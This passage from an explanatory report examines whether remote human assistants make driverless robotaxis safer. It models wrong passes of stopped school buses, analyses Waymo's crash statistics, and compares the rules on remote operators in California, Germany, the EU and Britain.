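| Decide alone, with 2% wrong passes | 200 | 100 |
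| Decide alone, with 0.5% wrong passes | 50 | 100 |
| Wait until its sensors show it may go | 0 | 100 |
| Wait in half the cases, decide alone in the rest with 2% wrong passes | 100 | 100 |

The same assistant, with the same error rate, can make the fleet safer or more dangerous. In the last row, the two effects cancel out. A company that publishes only its assistants' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether remote assistance reduces crashes overall.

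An onboard check improves the result in every row:

wrong passes after asking = questions × assistant's error rate × (1 − share of errors the vehicle catches)

If the vehicle caught half of the assistant's errors, asking for help would lead to 50 wrong passes instead of 100. It probably catches a small share of errors on questions like the one in Austin.

Shorter stops also improve safety somewhat, because another car could hit a waiting vehicle. If each of the 10,000 stops became a minute shorter, the fleet would spend 167 fewer hours standing in the road. There are 100 shortened stops for every extra wrong pass, so asking reduces overall harm only if an extra minute of waiting does, on average, more than a hundredth as much harm as a wrong pass. That seems unlikely on a quiet residential street with children nearby. It could easily be true for a different kind of question on a fast road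 or in front of a fire station.

In Austin, assistance caused the violation if the vehicle would otherwise have waited. If the vehicle would have driven on after a few seconds anyway, the assistant only failed to prevent the violation. Nothing published so far shows what the vehicle would have done without assistance.

The calculation also leaves out the buses that the vehicle didn't ask about. Suppose the fleet meets 100,000 buses, asks about 10,000, and wrongly passes 0.5% of the other 90,000. That adds 450 wrong passes that no assistant sees. The total would be 650 without assistance, 550 with the assistants, and 450 with perfect assistants. In this example, teaching the vehicle to recognize its doubtful cases would prevent more wrong passes than hiring better assistants, which is essentially Koopman's argument about vehicles that fail to ask.

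### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has published the most detailed crash comparisons of these companies. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver on board. Waymo reports that its vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction for suspected serious injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

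The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because such crashes are rare. At the human crash rate that Waymo now uses, there would be about 12 of them in 56.7 million miles, so an 85% reduction implies that Waymo had about two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

Waymo's newer figures use the same general method and cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and the human crashes from police records. The comparison works as follows:

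- The human rate includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, without freeways.
- Waymo adjusts the rate for each city to reflect the areas where its vehicles drive most.
- For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
- It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The table gives the results. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo published, and the 95% intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation for rare events.

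| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human rate. The correction for unreported crashes could be wrong, because the share that goes unreported may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, since Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San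 Francisco.

Even with these uncertainties, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo slightly overstates the result when it says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. That number is an estimate of crashes avoided, assuming one injured person in each, and is as uncertain as the percentages.

All of these figures describe Waymo's whole operation, including its remote assistants. Assistants were on duty throughout, and the human drivers in the comparison had no equivalent. Because the study has no group of Waymo vehicles that drove without assistance, its figures cannot show whether the assistants prevented injury crashes or caused them.

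### What can be inferred about the assistants

At intersections, Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. That difference accounts for 46% of the overall reduction. Most such crashes develop within a second or two, so a remote assistant's advice could rarely have prevented them. The onboard software is probably responsible for most of the reduction, although an assistant may occasionally have kept a vehicle from entering an intersection at the wrong time.

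Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much smaller for rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, compared with 169 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 48%. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A vehicle that stops in a lane to wait for help could contribute to a rear-end crash. But the pattern could also arise without such waits, because a vehicle that rarely hits others can still be hit by inattentive drivers at ordinary red lights. Waymo could distinguish the two explanations by reporting how many of the 88 vehicles had an open request for remote assistance.

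The totals limit how much harm the assistants can have caused. Bad advice can have contributed to at most 183 injury crashes, the total for the vehicles in the comparison. Even if it contributed to all of them, which is implausible, the vehicles still had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. There is no similar limit on the benefit, because nobody knows how many crashes the vehicles would have had without help.

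The limit only applies to crashes that Waymo counted. To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. The moped rider who fell in San Francisco in January 2024, after a Waymo started on a red light, would not appear in the comparison even if he had been badly hurt. The comparison also omits cases where a Waymo passed a school bus, and any patient who waited longer for an ambulance during the December 2025 blackout. Remote assistance has drawn the most criticism for these incidents.

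Assistance might also reduce crashes indirectly. If driverless service would be impractical without it, and robotaxi trips replace trips by human drivers, then assistance prevents some injuries by keeping the vehicles available. Miller argues more broadly that delaying automation means accepting about 40,000 American road deaths a year. The size of the benefit depends on how far robotaxis drive empty and which trips they replace. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are without a passenger, so a 10-mile ride can involve almost 20 miles of driving. If the same were true everywhere, replacing a trip in someone's own car would reduce injury crashes by about 64%, not 82%. Replacing a bus ride or a walk might not reduce them at all.

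### Do crash reports record remote advice?

Researchers could estimate the assistants' contribution more directly if crash reports showed when someone had given advice. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which assistance played a part. Interiano answered for Aurora by repeating that its specialists do not operate the trucks. The others varied:

- Motional said it had never had such a crash or near miss.
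- Zoox said that its crash reports to NHTSA would show whether assistance had played any role, and that it does not ask the agency to keep its narratives confidential.
- May Mobility pointed to NHTSA's crash data and said that its assistants cannot override the vehicle.
- Waymo withheld the information as confidential, though it publishes its crash narratives.
- Nuro reported 1.7 million automated miles without an at-fault incident but did not address the assistants' role.
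- Tesla did not answer.

Motional gave the clearest answer, but its vehicles typically still had a person on board. Aurora and May Mobility described who controls the vehicle, which doesn't settle whether advice contributed to a crash, because a remote assistant can give a wrong answer without controlling the vehicle.

Public crash reports don't reliably record remote operators' advice, though Zoox's statement may well be true of its own reports. Koopman quotes a March 2024 Forbes article which says that, by Waymo's account, a remote operator's incorrect command sent the vehicle through the red light in San Francisco. Waymo's report to NHTSA doesn't mention an operator, so a search of the federal data for remote involvement would miss the case.

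Tesla's reports sometimes omit even a remote driver, so a database search that finds no remote assistant is weak evidence that none was involved.

Waymo could fix much of this by adding a column to the list it already publishes of its NHTSA report numbers, which shows the outcomes each crash falls under. The column would record whether the vehicle had an open request for remote assistance, or had received an answer, in the minute before the crash. This would not prove that the advice caused a crash, but researchers would know which of the 183 injury crashes to examine.

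### The data needed to isolate the effect

The companies already collect most of the data researchers would need. Waymo logs every interaction. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software. May Mobility adds each assistant's proposal to the vehicle's log and records the assistants' screens, but it does not keep the raw sensor stream after a session. The table lists the records that would matter most.

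| Data | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| Requests, including those the ADS resolved itself | How often the vehicle was unsure, and about what |
| Answers, with the views the assistant had | Whether a careful person could have answered correctly |
| Suggestions the ADS refused or delayed | How well the onboard check works |
| Errors, including harmless ones | The error rate for each type of question |
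| Waits, with the place and speed of traffic | How long vehicles stood where they could be hit |
| Outcomes in the following minutes | Crashes, near misses, violations and blocked emergency vehicles |
| The ADS's best guess before the answer | What the advice replaced |

Companies are least likely to publish the last item, which is the one that distinguishes the rows of the school bus example. A vehicle could record what it would have done if no assistant had been available, then wait for the answer as usual, so the test would put nobody at extra risk. Reviewers would later compare the ADS's planned action and the assistant's answer with what was happening on the street. Assistance helped if the ADS was wrong and the assistant was right, and it did harm if the ADS was right and the assistant was wrong.

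The records would still leave out situations in which the vehicle should have requested help but didn't. Reviewers would need to watch a random sample of ordinary driving to find these, marking the moments when a careful driver would have been unsure. Otherwise a company could improve its results by having its vehicles request help only with easy questions.

A direct trial, in which some vehicles receive help and others wait or decide alone, would give cleaner evidence, but injury crashes are too rare to make one practical. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 4.5 billion miles of driving to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the two groups. That would take more than 20 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026. Leaving vehicles without help in front of a school bus or an ambulance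 would also be hard to justify.

Remote assistants' errors are much easier to measure than crashes. If reviewers checked 10,000 answers and found 100 mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A large fleet might produce that many answers in a few days. Companies could also replay recorded scenes in simulation, once with the assistant's answer and once with the vehicle waiting or deciding alone. The result would depend on how accurately the simulation predicted what other road users would do, so it would be more convincing for a closed lane than for children around a bus.

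Researchers could also compare safety before and after a company changes its policy. Waymo's vehicles no longer need to request confirmation at dark traffic signals in areas that staff have marked as blacked out. Near misses at those signals could be compared with near misses from earlier outages, when the vehicles sometimes waited for confirmation. Researchers would have to allow for other software updates in the meantime and for the rarity of large blackouts.

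## What do laws require of remote operations?

California has binding rules for remote assistants and remote drivers, and Germany has regulated a similar job since 2021. The United States has no federal standard for either role. The existing rules deal mostly with the operator's license and training, the connection to the vehicle, and how quickly a company must answer a call from a fire crew. Neither California nor Germany seems to limit how long a vehicle may wait for remote help or how often that help may be wrong.

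### Is there a federal standard?

Federal law covers remote assistance only indirectly. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and the agency can investigate a defect, as it did after Waymos passed stopped school buses. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance, and none seems to have been adopted by early December. Only about half of the states had laws or regulations on self-driving cars in February, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*.

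The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill now before Congress, could weaken the state rules. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced it on 5 February 2026. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, the discussion draft would override state restrictions on automated vehicles and replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national data repository. States could no longer require crash reports that the repository already covered. The bill's final wording would determine how much of California's law on remote staff survives.

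Representative Kevin Mullin of California objected that the bill adds no meaningful data requirements beyond the crash reports NHTSA already collects, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that supporters of Mullin's own bill want nationwide standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews.

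### What came of Markey's investigation?

The day after Markey wrote to the seven companies in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him at a Senate hearing that some of its assistants work overseas. Markey's office reported on 31 March that Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of its assistants had no American driver's license.

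Markey opposes overseas staff partly on national security grounds. In his February announcement, issued with the letters, he warned that hostile actors could physically take over a foreign center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If Waymo's tools work as the company describes, this overstates the control they allow, because its assistants cannot steer or accelerate. An intruder could still give false answers to many vehicles at once, and the onboard check might not catch them all. Guarding against this mainly means securing the center and its software, wherever the center is.

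The companies' main reply was that their assistants advise and do not drive, and Waymo also defended its overseas staff's training and connection.

Along with the findings, Markey sent a letter urging NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, to investigate the whole industry's use of remote assistants. He also promised a bill that would set standards for the assistants' location, qualifications and latency, and "robust reporting requirements", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). No such bill seems to have been introduced. His AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles driven and unplanned stoppages, dates from 29 January, five days before he sent the letters.

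### Who counts as the driver?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the state's definitions on 28 April 2026 in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They closely follow SAE's because the DMV changed its first draft after companies complained that the draft did not match industry standards, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

California's regulation counts a person who alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition as a remote assistant. This role fits awkwardly into SAE's definitions because a stop doesn't help the trip continue. The regulation also requires every assistant to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. Since real-time braking counts as remote driving, a company that wants its staff to remain assistants presumably has to build this as a command that the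 ADS carries out. In Britain, someone who watched the road to give that command would legally be driving.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, gives the remote person a separate legal role, that of technical supervisor. The supervisor can approve or specify a maneuver, which the vehicle then performs by itself, and can deactivate the driving function. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial, covers remote driving and makes the remote person the vehicle's legal driver.

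European Union law addresses remote operations through vehicle type approval. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles, recognizes a "remote intervention operator", but this person does not drive because the ADS must keep performing the dynamic driving task. A manufacturer therefore can't use remote driving to make up for an ADS that fails the regulation's tests. National traffic law still determines who may work as a remote intervention operator.

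### Licenses, training and location

California regulates remote drivers much more strictly than remote assistants. The table compares the two sets of requirements in Article 3.7.

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's license | Valid | Valid, and held for three years |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years |
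| State permit | None | Remote Driver Permit |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No requirement | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
| Working hours | No limit | Federal trucking limits, for heavy vehicles only |

These sections are part of the rules for test vehicles. A January 2026 draft of the California DMV's companion rules also applied them to vehicles in commercial service.

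The difference makes sense for driving records, since a history of speeding reveals little about how well someone reads a picture of a lane closure. It is harder to justify for fatigue, because a tired assistant can misread a school bus as easily as a tired remote driver can misjudge a gap in traffic. Trucking rules limit a remote driver of a heavy vehicle to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working period, but they set no limit for an assistant who advises the same truck.

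The license requirement is also less strict than it appears. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts as valid, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore keep advising vehicles in California if they meet the other conditions.

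California's SB 1246, by state senator Dave Cortese, tightens the rule for remote drivers. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to *SB 1246* (2026) from GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service. The bill sent to the governor requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American license, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The law is probably not yet in force, because most California laws take effect on the following 1 January.

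The summary from Cortese's office applies the location rule only to remote drivers. If the law does the same, the rule will not affect Waymo's overseas staff, who are assistants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized an early version of the bill for imposing the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants, including a California license, although their tasks are very different. By July, the bill also covered "local incident technicians", according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). When a vehicle has to be moved by hand, technicians near the scene could help more than a license rule.

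Germany requires far more of its technical supervisors. They need a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driver's license and training from the manufacturer. An engineer may better understand why a sensor has failed, but an engineering background is not obviously relevant to deciding whether a school bus has its signals on, which was the question in Austin. The requirement also makes staff scarcer and more expensive. France requires its remote operators to hold a license for the type of vehicle and an authorization based on training. These operators may order, change or interrupt a maneuver, or approve one the system proposes.

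A location rule would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the assistant was already in the United States, in Michigan. It also would not have shortened the waits during the San Francisco blackout, because those waits came from hundreds of vehicles requesting help at the same time.

### How quickly must someone respond?

California's time limits apply to contact from emergency crews. Under Article 3.7, remote staff must answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and must respond just as quickly to a police officer or firefighter who uses the vehicle's own voice link. The person who answers must have situation awareness of the vehicle. Someone on the remote staff must also be able to immobilize the vehicle, let the responders move it, or have it move as the responders direct. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which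 tracks technology regulation.

This rule addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the December 2025 blackout. A few people should be enough to meet the limit if they don't also answer the vehicles' requests. The San Francisco dispatchers' calls that day totaled a little over two and a half hours. Even if all of them fell between 3 PM and 8:30 PM, an average of less than one caller was on the line at a time, so a few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered nearly every call immediately.

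California sets no deadline for clearing the road, and a quick answer from remote staff doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will be moved quickly. At the mass shooting in Austin, the police officer took nearly a minute to move the Waymo after getting into it.

Emergency officials can also send a message telling a fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company must pass the instruction to its vehicles within two minutes. If the vehicles don't comply with the restriction, the company may lose its permit or have its service limited, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

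On the evening of the blackout, San Francisco sent its first message about the Grant Avenue fire at 5:32 PM. The new rule would have required Waymo to instruct its vehicles by 5:34, nine minutes before a dispatcher phoned about one that was in the way. This could have kept other vehicles from entering the street, but it would not have freed one that was already stuck, because the two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to the vehicle's departure.

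For requests that come from the vehicle itself, the company only has to describe its response times, how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available. The DMV can therefore question a company that staffs for an average day, but the company doesn't have to meet a minimum staffing level. Not setting a minimum is reasonable up to a point, since preventing requests works better than keeping hundreds of assistants idle. A more useful requirement would be a test of how the company's fleet behaves when a large share of its vehicles send requests within a few minutes.

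### Connection quality

Article 3.7 likewise requires an applicant for a driverless permit to give the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and to describe the tests showing that its operations are robust at those delays. The applicant must also monitor the link continuously, use a redundant network, and explain what the vehicle does if the connection degrades or fails. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no latency figures, but they would have to give them to the DMV to run driverless vehicles in California.

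The regulation sets no latency limit for remote assistants, though Markey's promised bill would include a latency standard. Latency is only a small part of the wait for an answer, so a limit on how old the assistant's information may be when the vehicle acts would do more for safety.

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a sufficiently stable and secure radio link, and to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the link drops. Germany's ordinance on remote driving also requires a vehicle that loses its connection to bring itself to a safe state. Brettin and colleagues wanted a safety case to be based on this ability.

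### What must companies record and report?

California has replaced its disengagement reports for vehicles in testing with reports on system failures, hard braking, miles driven and "vehicle immobilizations". For each immobilization, the company must state how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, the road's speed limit, what staff tried before someone moved the vehicle, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others in the fleet were stuck at the same time.

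This is the most useful reporting rule for remote operations, but it leaves out most waits for remote help. A stop counts only if it is in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A 20-minute wait doesn't count if the vehicle drives on once an assistant answers. During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve the vehicle after only about 4% of Waymo's long stops, so the new reports would leave out the rest.

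The wrong answer in Austin would also have gone unreported in California. Nothing in the California State Assembly's account of the new reports covers mistakes by assistants, and the vehicle neither crashed nor got stuck. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a crash recorder as storing technical information about the vehicle's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision, so the recorder need not contain the assistant's answer and would preserve nothing without a collision.

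Germany's law is better on this point because it requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, to store data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes and after conflicts such as near misses. The data include the times at which the supervisor approved maneuvers, the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and the latency and bandwidth of the connection. An investigator could use this record to compare what the vehicle detected with what the human told it. But the data are not automatically public, so they don't show the public how often supervisors are wrong.

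### Who is liable for bad advice?

If a driverless vehicle in California breaks a traffic law because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, the police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice applies to violations in autonomous mode, and the automated driving system (ADS) is still driving during remote assistance, so the police do not have to establish whether the software or the assistant made the mistake. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

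The notice carries no specified penalty, and the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with such a notice. But since April 2026, the DMV has been able to reduce the size of a fleet, restrict its hours or area, or require a person on board. Before then, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. If a company's remote staff repeatedly gave wrong answers about school buses, for instance, the DMV could now keep the company's vehicles off the road while children are traveling to school.

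A vehicle is no longer in autonomous mode while a person drives it remotely, so the remote driver is presumably responsible for any traffic violation. This may be why the DMV requires each remote driver's name and license number. Compensation after a crash falls mainly under state liability law. Whether the remote worker was assisting or driving, an injured person may be able to claim against the company as the worker's employer or as the maker of the system.

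Bryant Walker Smith told senators at the February hearing that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles "are the drivers". On that view, a company cannot escape responsibility in a dispute over remote advice by blaming a contractor's employee. German law is similar on compensation. The vehicle's keeper is liable for harm the vehicle causes, regardless of fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the technical supervisor.

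Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also places responsibility on companies. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. That role would include most remote assistance. The act leaves the detailed conditions for these operators to secondary regulations. The government planned to open permits for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and to complete the full system in the second half of 2027, so the permanent rules for remote staff are not yet in place.

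### Could a rule have prevented the wrong answer in Austin?

California's training rules come closest to addressing wrong answers. A company may assign a request only to an assistant it has certified for that type of request, and its assessments must be good enough to show whether the assistant is ready. But Waymo was already certifying its assistants by type of request when one of them answered "No" in Austin. The regulation does not set a pass mark, require a second opinion on dangerous questions, or specify how clear the assistant's view must be.

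German law requires the vehicle to check any maneuver the supervisor specifies, and to stop in a minimal risk condition instead if the maneuver would endanger people. American companies only promise such a check. The legal requirement probably would not have changed what happened in Austin, where nothing seems to have blocked the path past the bus.

The Reason Foundation wants regulators to set performance standards for remote assistants instead of requiring qualifications. This would mean limiting how often assistants give wrong answers to each type of question, whatever their license or location. Such a limit would be a better safety rule than a license or location requirement, but a regulator would first need the companies' error rates, which the new California reports do not include.
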